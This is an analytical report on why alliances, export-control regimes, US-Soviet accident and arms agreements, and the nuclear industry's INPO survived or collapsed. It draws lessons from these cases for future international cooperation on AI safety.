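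But members had spent much of the year quarrelling over Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked in February. The Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* recounts that Spain refused to let American forces use its airspace or jointly operated bases for the war, Italy raised legal objections, and Britain hesitated. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth called the refusals "shameful" and announced a review of American forces in Europe. According to press reports, the Pentagon was considering cutting the fighter jets it assigns to NATO by a third and the strategic bombers by half. President Trump also renewed his threats to take Greenland from Denmark, another member. ICDS notes that he avoided the question in Ankara when asked whether the United States would defend its allies from an attack.

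The Dublin City University commentary *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026) counts six clauses in the declaration, compared with nearly forty points two years earlier, and takes this as a sign of a narrower alliance. The shorter text may mean that members have found their focus again, or that they agree on less. *Assessing Ankara* (Gisclon, 2026) gives some support to the second reading, since it mentions that the declaration left out controversial language about China.

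The quarrel had eased somewhat by November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that allies expected about 5,000 of the roughly 80,000 American troops to leave, not the 25,000 they had feared. The change came partly because Washington approved of Europe's higher spending, and partly because the Pentagon had realised how heavily it depended on European bases for the war in Iran. Those bases date from the effort to contain the Soviet Union, and Wallander had listed them among NATO's general assets.

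### Other explanations for NATO's survival

At least four other explanations compete with Wallander's, and most of the evidence from the 1990s fits several of them.

American leadership is the simplest explanation for NATO's survival. The United States wanted NATO to continue and had the power to ensure that it did. Wallander replies that the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a pan-European forum, also grew in the 1990s, although the United States did little for either. Their growth shows that European institutions could grow without an American sponsor, but not that NATO could have. One of Wallander's interviewees conceded that the American air force had carried out 85% of the mission in Kosovo.

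The American drawdown offers a better test. If American leadership held NATO together, Europeans should turn to separate arrangements as the United States does less. If NATO's assets held it together, they should keep using its headquarters, planning and standards. So far they are doing some of both. ICDS reports that European members and Canada have assigned many more units to NATO and filled almost 90% of the air defence gap that American withdrawals left. But a group of Ukraine's supporters has also announced a missile defence project outside NATO. Fear of Russia also rose while American commitment fell, so Europeans might have cooperated more closely in any case.

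Thies (2009) argues in *Why NATO Endures* that NATO has survived because its members are democracies. In Thies's account, allies before 1939 often feared each other as much as they feared the enemy, whereas democracies quarrel without fearing one another. Their elections also keep bringing in leaders who want to repair relations, and none wants to be remembered for wrecking NATO. This could explain why the alliance has outlived so many crises that commentators thought would be fatal.

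The Western European Union comes close to being an alliance of democracies without institutional assets, so it helps separate the effects of the two. Its members were all democracies, and its treaty promised mutual defence at least as strongly as NATO's, but it had hardly any military structure. Governments passed over it when they needed to act in Bosnia and Kosovo, and it closed in 2011. This favours Wallander but isn't decisive, because the European Union had taken over much of its work. The threats against Greenland are harder to reconcile with Thies's argument, because if Denmark has come to fear the United States, elections in both countries did not prevent it.

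A third possibility is that the threat never really went away. Wallander names American worry about a resurgent Russia as one reason for keeping NATO, and a government might pay a small premium to insure against a large danger. It would then keep the headquarters and cut the tanks, as Wallander also predicted. The two explanations differ over Bosnia, because a country that wanted only insurance against Russia had no reason to risk the alliance's reputation in a Balkan civil war. The insurance explanation also implies that support for NATO should be strongest near Russia, and today's defence spending roughly matches this. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Poland is heading towards 5% of its national income and the Baltic states already spend 3.5% or more, while Trump singled out Spain for spending too little. For the 1990s, the best evidence would be cabinet papers showing how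 often ministers mentioned Russia when they decided to keep paying for NATO.

It seems unlikely that NATO survived because its officials were protecting their jobs. Self-interested officials should have seized on new missions and defended their posts, but NATO's military at first resisted peacekeeping, and the alliance cut its command headquarters from 65 to 20. *When NATO adapts*, a doctoral dissertation, does find that NATO's norms, procedures and personalities shape how it changes, and that former officials use their contacts to solve its problems long after leaving. But this is evidence that insiders influenced how NATO adapted, not that they kept a useless organisation alive.

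None of the four explanations can be ruled out, and they may depend on each other. Wallander's most persuasive claim is the modest one that American leaders who wanted to act in Bosnia could do so because NATO's headquarters already existed, and might not have tried to build one from nothing.

### SEATO

The United States founded SEATO in 1954, after France's defeat in Vietnam, to stop communism from spreading through Southeast Asia. Only two of its eight members, Thailand and the Philippines, were in the region. The others were the United States, Britain, France, Australia, New Zealand and Pakistan.

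SEATO's members never agreed on which threat they feared. The United States formally limited its commitment to cases of communist aggression, while Pakistan wanted support against India, which was not communist. France had already lost its colonies in the region and soon lost interest in the alliance. Britain wanted to avoid a larger war. Thailand worried most about the fighting next door in Laos. When communist forces gained ground there in 1961, Thailand wanted SEATO to intervene, but Britain and France opposed this and SEATO did nothing. The next year the United States assured Thailand that its obligation under the treaty did not depend on the other members' agreement. This protected Thailand but made the organisation largely irrelevant.

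SEATO had few institutions for resolving such disagreements. It had a headquarters in Bangkok, a small military planning office and regular exercises, but no permanent forces and no joint command. Australia, New Zealand, Thailand and the Philippines sent troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, but as individual countries rather than as a SEATO force.

The timing of SEATO's end is a problem for any theory that ties cooperation to the level of danger. Pakistan left in the early 1970s. In 1975 communist forces took South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, which brought the threat SEATO was meant to prevent to Thailand's border. That September the members voted to dissolve the organisation, and it closed in June 1977. By then the United States had improved its relations with China, and Thailand and the Philippines had opened diplomatic relations with Beijing. They still had reason to be afraid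 but no longer believed that SEATO could help, which is one of Walt's causes of alliance collapse.

A few of SEATO's side projects outlasted it. In 1959 it opened a graduate school of engineering in Bangkok, which became the independent Asian Institute of Technology. It also supported a cholera laboratory in Dhaka, then in East Pakistan, which is now an international health research centre. Researchers there helped develop oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of sugar, salts and water that has saved millions of lives. Neither institution had needed SEATO's members to agree about communism, and both did work that other funders were willing to pay for. Wallander would expect such general assets to survive, although these did so by leaving the alliance and did nothing to save it.

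### The Warsaw Pact

The Warsaw Pact ended despite its well-developed institutions. The Soviet Union and seven Eastern European states founded it in 1955, and by the 1970s it had a joint command, a political committee, and regular meetings of defence and foreign ministers. Its armies used Soviet weapons and procedures, so they were in some ways more compatible than NATO's. If only the number of general assets mattered, the Pact should have been able to adapt.

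But a Soviet officer always led the joint command, and the Soviet Union decided the pact's purpose. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving, Soviet troops invaded. The pact's only large combined operation in Europe was the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, one of its own members. NATO's procedures for managing mistrust reassured its smaller members about the larger ones, but for several Warsaw Pact members, the Soviet Union was itself the greatest danger.

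Eastern European governments did have some real fears of outsiders. Poland had acquired large areas of German land after the Second World War and wanted certainty about its western border. This was one of the few Polish concerns that the Warsaw Pact addressed, and Germany settled it by signing a border treaty in November 1990.

Mikhail Gorbachev had by then made clear that the Soviet Union would no longer hold its allies by force. In June 1990 the pact's members agreed to consider turning it into an alliance of equal, democratic states. This would have given it a new purpose, as NATO found for itself, but few members wanted it. After Soviet troops killed civilians in Lithuania in January 1991, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland pressed for a quick end. The members closed the pact's military structures in March and dissolved it on July 1, nearly six months before the Soviet Union itself dissolved.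 Several former members then sought to replace Soviet procedures with NATO's.

*Alliances as Institutions* (Rafferty 2000) compares four Cold War alliances and offers a way to fit this into an institutionalist theory. Joint structures can create loyalty to an alliance as well as practical benefits. Members who are loyal and satisfied with the alliance's performance extend it to new tasks, while those who are satisfied but not loyal leave it as it is. Loyal but dissatisfied members try to save it by cutting back its goals. Members dissolve it only if they are neither satisfied nor loyal, as in the Warsaw Pact once the threat of invasion had gone. The weakness of this scheme is that loyalty is hard to measure except by watching who stays, which is the circularity Wallander was trying to escape.

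The Warsaw Pact exposes a gap in Wallander's theory, which is about what members gain and lose when they are free to choose. An institution's procedures are worth keeping only if its members would have chosen them. An outsider inspecting the pact's headquarters in 1985 would have seen an active staff, busy committees and frequent exercises, but could not have told how many members would stay if the Soviet Union let them leave.

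### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950. It had no treaty and only a small staff. It eventually had 17 members, which were every NATO country of the time except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses that they would not freely sell to communist countries.

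The committee's strongest power was over exceptions. If a company wanted to sell a sensitive listed item to the Soviet Union, its government had to bring the case to CoCom, and a single objection could block the sale. Governments rarely give other countries this kind of control over their own companies. They accepted it because the goods could end up in weapons pointed at them, and because they depended on the United States for protection. Even so, in the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg evaded the controls and supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

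The case for such controls weakened quickly after 1989. Members shortened the industrial list, and exporters looked forward to new customers in Eastern Europe. Western governments also wanted Boris Yeltsin's reforms in Russia to succeed, and Yeltsin objected to a system that still treated his country as an enemy. These governments had become more worried about sales to countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Controls on those sales needed Russia's help because it was a large arms exporter, but Russia was unlikely to join a committee created to deny it technology. In November 1993 the members decided to close CoCom, and it ended on March 31, 1994.

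CoCom's members closed it before they had agreed on a replacement. For the next two years, each government kept applying the old lists on its own. Thirty-three countries, including Russia, launched the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. It now has 42 members and a small secretariat in Vienna.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and other communist states | No named country |
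| Lists of controlled technology | Agreed by all members | Agreed by all members, starting from CoCom's lists |
| Who decides on a sensitive sale | The whole committee, where one member could block it | The exporting government alone |
| Information about sales | Members reviewed sensitive cases beforehand | Members report some sales and refusals, mostly afterwards |

CoCom's control lists survived, along with the experts who meet to update them. Their work was valuable because a common list gives companies roughly the same rules in every member country. Members lost their veto over each other's exports. American negotiators wanted members to consult each other before some sales, but the others did not agree. Under Wassenaar, if one member refuses to export something sensitive and another then approves an essentially identical sale, the second only has to tell the others within 60 days, by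 which time the goods may have shipped.

Most of this fits Wallander's theory. The technical lists were a general asset, since a machine tool has the same military uses whoever buys it, while the list of forbidden countries was specific to the Cold War. The veto fits less well, because it could have blocked sales to Iran as easily as sales to Russia. Members gave it up because they no longer shared an enemy dangerous enough to make them accept another country's judgment about their exports. So whether an asset can be put to a new use depends on the members' consent as well as on its design.

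Wassenaar was set up in calmer times, and its members later found a drawback to admitting Russia, the former target. They change the control lists by consensus, so one country can block a new control, though it cannot stop another's exports. Since 2022, Western governments have complained that Russia obstructs additions. When the United States and several allies again saw an adversary threat in the same kinds of technology, they had to work around Wassenaar. In 2024 they adopted matching controls on some quantum computing and chipmaking technology without waiting for it to act, and the United States has since formed a separate group, Pax Silica, to cooperate on AI supply chains.

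### Does cooperation need a threat?

Alliances can outlast the threat they were formed against, and a continuing threat does not always hold them together. NATO never fired a shot in combat during the Cold War, but it fought in the two decades after the Soviet collapse. SEATO fell apart while its enemy was winning. Fear of Russia has not kept NATO's members from threatening each other over Greenland and Iran in 2026.

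These cases better support a narrower claim, that after the threat faded, members kept talking, sharing standards and paying a common staff, but withdrew the power to stop each other from doing something profitable. They kept the first three because these require little and leave every government free to refuse. CoCom's veto is the clearest example of a power they withdrew, and the Warsaw Pact lost its control over its members as soon as force no longer backed it. NATO never required as much, since its members normally keep full command of their own troops and lend them to NATO's commanders for particular purposes. Germany is a partial exception because it still has no nuclear weapons, which Wallander credits partly to NATO. But most Germans have not wanted such weapons, so their government gives up little by going without them.

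An AI agreement that let one government delay the release of another country's frontier model would resemble CoCom's veto more than anything in NATO, and would be among the first that governments dropped if their alarm faded. Shared methods for testing models are more like CoCom's technical lists and are more likely to last. Unfortunately, a serious danger might require the first kind of agreement.

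These are only four cases, and all involved adversaries who could grow weaker or change sides. Yeltsin could ask to be treated as a friend, and CoCom's members had something to gain by agreeing. With a shared hazard, there is no adversary to make such an offer, so governments would have to decide for themselves that the danger had passed.

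## American and Soviet agreements to prevent accidents and war

The United States and the Soviet Union prepared to fight each other during the Cold War, but both faced the danger that an accident or a misread signal could start a nuclear war neither wanted. Their agreements to prevent this resemble AI safety cooperation more closely than an alliance does, because the two countries were rivals and created the danger themselves. Several of these agreements are still in force after fifty years or more, while the treaties that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons have all ended.

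### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. During the crisis that followed, the two leaders struggled to keep up with each other's messages. Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement, and a tougher message arrived before John F. Kennedy had answered it. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving urgent coded reports for Moscow to a telegraph company's bicycle messenger.

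The Cuban missile crisis ended on October 28, 1962. Less than eight months later, on June 20, 1963, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals, and it opened on August 30. It carried typed messages, which are harder to misunderstand than speech and give leaders time to think. During the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft over the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship, not to join the war. The hotline has outlasted the Soviet Union, although the Kremlin's spokesman said in November 2024 that it was not in use.

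The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963, after less than two weeks of final negotiations. The treaty, which took effect that October, bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The agreements came quickly after the Cuban missile crisis partly because most of the work was already done. Test ban talks had begun in 1958, and the public had worried about radioactive fallout since an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing crew in 1954. The talks had stalled over underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. After the crisis, the two countries left underground tests out of the treaty. American officials had also proposed a direct communications link before the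 crisis. Fear gave both leaders a reason to complete agreements their diplomats had already been working on, which suggests that anyone hoping to use future alarm about AI would benefit from having a draft agreement ready.

The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before it, all the later ones underground. Once fallout had dropped, the public lost interest in a complete ban. Governments did not open one for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

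### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet forces routinely harassed each other at sea, with ships bumping hulls and aircraft making mock attacks. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010) describes two collisions on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan in 1967. They only dented the ships, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested allowing American captains to use weapons in future. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

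No single crisis forced the governments to act, and they took much longer than they had in 1963. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The navies then needed only two rounds of negotiation, and they signed the agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972. It regulates behaviour on and above the high seas:

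- Ships must keep clear of each other and of the other side's formations, including when they are spying on them.
- Ships and aircraft may not simulate attacks on the other side.
- Ships may not shine lights on the other side's bridge or launch objects towards its ships.
- Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Each side must give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

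A protocol in 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

The agreement leaves out the most sensitive subjects. It puts no limit on the size or weapons of either navy. At American insistence, it has no rules for submarines operating against other submarines, as *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes. The Soviet negotiators wanted minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused, so commanders must judge for themselves how close is dangerous. Moss notes in a U.S. Naval Institute article that Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2016.

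Each side sends complaints through the naval attaché in the other's capital, so the navies deal with each other without waiting for diplomats. Delegations also meet every year to review recent incidents. The historian David Winkler considers these two provisions essential to the agreement's durability, according to McKinney's *Incidents at Sea* (2019), a review of Winkler's book of the same name.

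Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. This figure is second-hand, and the decline began while relations were generally improving and the United States was leaving Vietnam, so the agreement may not be the only cause. The 1973 war in the Middle East is better evidence. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and Pedrozo finds no serious incident between them.

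### How it fared when relations worsened

The agreement nearly lost its yearly review after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations in April 1980, all involving an American ship watching Soviet exercises. The navy's chief considered postponing the review, due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets might then call the agreement broken and demand to renegotiate it, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but turned down the lavish social programme, and their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

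The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships obstructed the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. In Winkler (2016), *Trust Began with a Lie*, the American fleet commander recalls invoking the agreement and telling the Soviets to "cut it out", which they did. At the next review, the Soviets worked hard to restore confidence. An American delegate thought they valued the agreement because it set their navy apart from the other Soviet services, none of which had such a relationship with its American counterpart. Walt expects a domestic group with a stake in an alliance to help keep it going. But the evidence comes almost entirely from Americans. McKinney criticises Winkler's book for using virtually no Russian sources, so we know little about what Soviet officers thought.

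The yearly meetings also helped with a dispute the agreement did not cover. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ones that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. Four months later, admirals from both navies discussed the incident frankly and made recommendations to their governments, which settled the legal question in 1989.

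After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the meetings became less regular and Russian pilots took more risks. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. Two months later the navies met and reaffirmed the agreement, Stars and Stripes (2016) reported. They met every summer from 2017 to 2019, missed 2020 because of the pandemic, and met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). That appears to be the last meeting the US Navy has announced.

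Neither country has renounced the agreement, but it may be losing its practical effect. In March 2023, a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the Americans had to bring the drone down. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023) called this the first physical contact between the two militaries since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia still wants more such agreements. Kartashov's *Denmark Rejects Russia's Proposal to Prevent Incidents at Sea* (2026) quotes the Russian embassy in Copenhagen complaining in October that Denmark would not discuss one, a month after a Russian warship fired flares towards a Danish helicopter. A country at war with its neighbour may want these agreements as a sign of normal relations, which gives others a reason to refuse.

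The American-Soviet model has not transferred well to China. The United States and China set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998, but Griffiths finds that these did nothing to prevent or resolve a 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter, which killed the Chinese pilot. Pedrozo argues that even a full copy of the 1972 agreement would fail. Washington and Moscow both wanted their navies to go anywhere, whereas China objects to American military activity near its coast. Most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies and fishing boats, which a deal between navies would not bind. An AI incident channel between the two governments would similarly fail to bind the companies that build and run AI models if it left them out.

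### The Nunn–Lugar programme

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Americans who had feared its strength began to worry about the security of the nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons it left behind. Some of the soldiers and scientists looking after them were no longer getting paid. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons, and the programme began that December.

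It produced unusually concrete results. By the time its main agreement with Russia ran out in 2013, the programme had helped to:

- deactivate more than 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads
- destroy about 900 land-based intercontinental missiles and nearly 700 submarine-launched ones
- dismantle 33 missile submarines and 155 bombers
- remove every nuclear warhead from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which it achieved by the end of 1996

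These numbers measure the work that the United States paid for, not how much that work reduced the danger. Russia would have retired some of the missiles anyway because they were old or because a treaty required it. But without the money, Russia would have retired them more slowly and guarded them less well in the meantime.

Russia announced in October 2012 that it would not renew the agreement. It could by then afford the work itself, and it disliked being treated as a recipient of aid. It also objected to terms that protected American contractors from liability for accidents and let Americans inspect work at military sites. A narrower agreement in 2013 kept some cooperation on guarding nuclear material but ended American help with dismantling missiles and bombers. In December 2014, after its seizure of Crimea and Western sanctions, Russia told the United States that it would end most of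 the remaining cooperation.

The danger of theft had fallen by then, but the two sides disagreed about by how much. American specialists still worried about security at Russian sites, while Russia thought it could handle security alone. Russia's view prevailed because the weapons were on its territory. The Pentagon had already begun using the programme's money and staff for other work, including the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons in the summer of 2014.

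### The end of New START

Between the 1970s and 2010, the two countries also signed treaties that limited their weapons directly. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea. It left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The remaining treaty, New START, was signed in 2010 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and, as Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* explains, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers.

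New START had lost most of its substance before it expired. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation but promised to keep to the limits. By 2024, the American government could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

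The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it ended on February 5, 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). American officials wanted a treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. One of them, Thomas DiNanno, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. China refused to join, saying the two largest nuclear powers should cut first.

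No treaty has replaced New START. Russia's foreign minister said in February that his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, but nobody can inspect either side. gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reports that on the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level contact between their militaries, suspended since 2021. Six months later they were still not discussing nuclear limits, and Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026) cites a source who said Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

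On November 19, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks", in the words of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) gives the promise little weight because the three countries, Britain and France have held a similar dialogue since 2010 with no tangible results on disarmament. Including China addresses the main American objection to New START, but a promise to talk requires almost nothing of the three presidents.

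### What the survivors have in common

Since 1988, the United States and Russia have notified each other before launching long-range missiles. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would continue these notifications. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory.

| Agreement | Limits weapons that a party may want | Lets foreigners into military sites or airspace | Regular meetings or inspections | Position in December 2026 |
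|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | No | No | No | In force |
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Slightly | No | No | In force |
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | No | No | Yes | In force, but no review announced since 2021 |
| Launch notifications (1988) | No | No | No | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Yes | No | Yes | United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ended in 2019 |
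| Nunn–Lugar in Russia | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly ended by 2015 |
| Open Skies (1992) | No | Yes | Yes | Both countries had left by the end of 2021 |
| New START (2010) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expired in February 2026 |

New START was as technical as any of these agreements, with detailed rules on how to count a bomber, so technical scope doesn't explain which ones survived. Low cost doesn't explain it either, because New START's inspections were cheap compared with missiles. Routine contact clearly helped the navies solve problems, but the Partial Test Ban has lasted without any, and New START did not survive even with inspections.

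The best predictor of whether an agreement lasted is whether it avoided limiting military power or exposing military secrets. All the agreements in the table that seriously limited weapons or gave foreigners access have ended between the United States and Russia, and all those that did neither are still in force. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, and there is at least one clear exception, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons and sends inspectors into both countries. Neither country has left, but both had largely stopped relying on chemical weapons by the time they joined, so they gave up little by accepting the ban.

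An agreement's survival also depends partly on whether it continues or expires by default. The Incidents at Sea Agreement renews itself every three years unless one side gives notice, so it can survive a period when nobody is willing to negotiate. New START could continue past 2026 only if both governments agreed on something new. Continuing by default protects an agreement from neglect, but not from a government determined to leave. The United States abandoned the two missile treaties even though they had no end date.

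Accident prevention also has an advantage over arms limits when relations worsen. Hostile navies meet more often and have more reason to fear a collision, which gave the American and Soviet navies a reason to keep their rules. McKinney reads Winkler's history as showing that navies can cooperate partly because of political tension. Under arms limits, hostility makes each side more eager to build weapons and quicker to suspect cheating, and this mutual fear undermined New START.

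So the agreements that survived did last largely because they constrained little, but they still had value. The three original signatories of the Partial Test Ban have never again tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, which has reduced people's exposure to fallout worldwide. The ban worked because governments could continue developing weapons by testing underground. An AI agreement might last for the same reason if it banned a dangerous practice for which developers had a safer substitute. A limit on how capable a model may be would leave developers without such a substitute, and would be closer to New START.

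Agreements that ended may still have succeeded. In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit the treaties between Washington and Moscow with dramatic cuts in both countries' nuclear stockpiles since the Cold War. Missiles destroyed under the Nunn–Lugar programme stayed destroyed after Russia ended it. Deleting a dangerous AI model would be less permanent, because a developer that knows how to train one can train it again.

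## Nuclear plant operators after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Companies can also build safety institutions after a scare, and American electric utilities built one of the strongest. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. By December, nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect all their plants. INPO still inspects them 47 years later, even though the United States has not had another meltdown at a commercial plant. The utilities have kept a body that can intrude deeply into their businesses, whereas CoCom's members gave up their veto over each other's exports once they felt safe.

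### Why one accident threatened every utility

Before the accident, the utilities had little to do with one another and relied heavily on government rules. William Lee, INPO's first chairman, admitted to federal regulators in March 1980 that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

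The accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island and put the owners of every other reactor at risk. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees (1994) took the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, from this speech. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain why McCarthy was right. Coal and gas plants can also make electricity, so the country could close all its reactors if the public turned against them. Japan closed nearly all of its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

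The utilities' shared threat therefore came from their own worst-run plants, much as AI developers create the hazard they face.

The Price-Anderson Act also tied the utilities together financially. Since 1975, it has required all reactor operators to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this made the operators each other's insurers, and that Three Mile Island made them realise it. But the operators did not police one another in the four years between the rule and the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that they started only after they had been through a major accident and begun paying premiums in advance.

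They then moved fast. Lee said the need for a new body had become clear by April and May 1979, months before the presidential commission on the accident reported in October and told the industry to set and police its own standards. By March 1980, INPO had an $11 million budget and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Its president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. By the end of 1980, every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

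### How INPO works

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, describes INPO's methods in detail because it wanted the oil industry to copy them. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors on 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors were permanent staff, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, watching operators handle simulated emergencies. They did not use checklists, since these might encourage managers to tick boxes.

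INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which means its problems are serious enough to shut it down. About 40% of plants were getting a 1, and 10% to 15% were getting a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. One of them called this "management by embarrassment" and told Rees that chief executives are egotistical people who all want to be a 1.

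The public never sees the grades or the inspection reports. INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found them carefully tactful, because the chief executives were nervous about what blunt written criticism might lead to. INPO now sends each report only to the plant's owner. It still passes on useful lessons to other plants, without naming the plant they came from.

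Poor grades also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, covers utilities for damage to their plants and for interruptions to their power. NEIL's staff may look at INPO's grades, and it charges utilities less for plants with good ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. INPO's founders had planned such a link from the start. Lee told the regulators in 1980 that INPO would certify which utilities were eligible for insurance against the cost of replacement power.

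INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, can. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC's power proved important at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors, wrote stern letters and met the company's executives, but little changed. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting it, INPO convened a panel of industry figures, which condemned the plan. The company's top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

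At Peach Bottom, more than two years of private pressure failed before the regulator stepped in, though people in the industry remember the case as proof of INPO's power. The panel's criticism was so damaging because the company by then needed permission to restart. Trout cites Rees and Neil Gunningham's argument that a constant threat of tougher regulation is crucial to sustaining the utilities' self-regulation.

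### Have American plants become safer?

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) provides the most careful measurement. It estimates the risk that a running reactor would have to shut down unexpectedly, using data from 47 reactors that were operating before 1976. Most such outages begin with a scram, a sudden automatic shutdown that strains the equipment and could turn a small fault into a serious accident. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. It fell significantly at 27 reactors and rose significantly at none.

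So most of the improvement came more than five years after Three Mile Island, when one might have expected alarm to be fading. This somewhat supports the institutionalist view, although Chernobyl gave the industry a new reason to worry in 1986.

Risk fell most at the reactors where it had been highest, as INPO intended. Part of this may be chance, since a reactor that has had a few unusually bad years will probably do better in the next few anyway. Peach Bottom's two reactors improved little. In 1986–91 their risk was still higher than at all but two of the other reactors, though those years include some operation before the shutdown.

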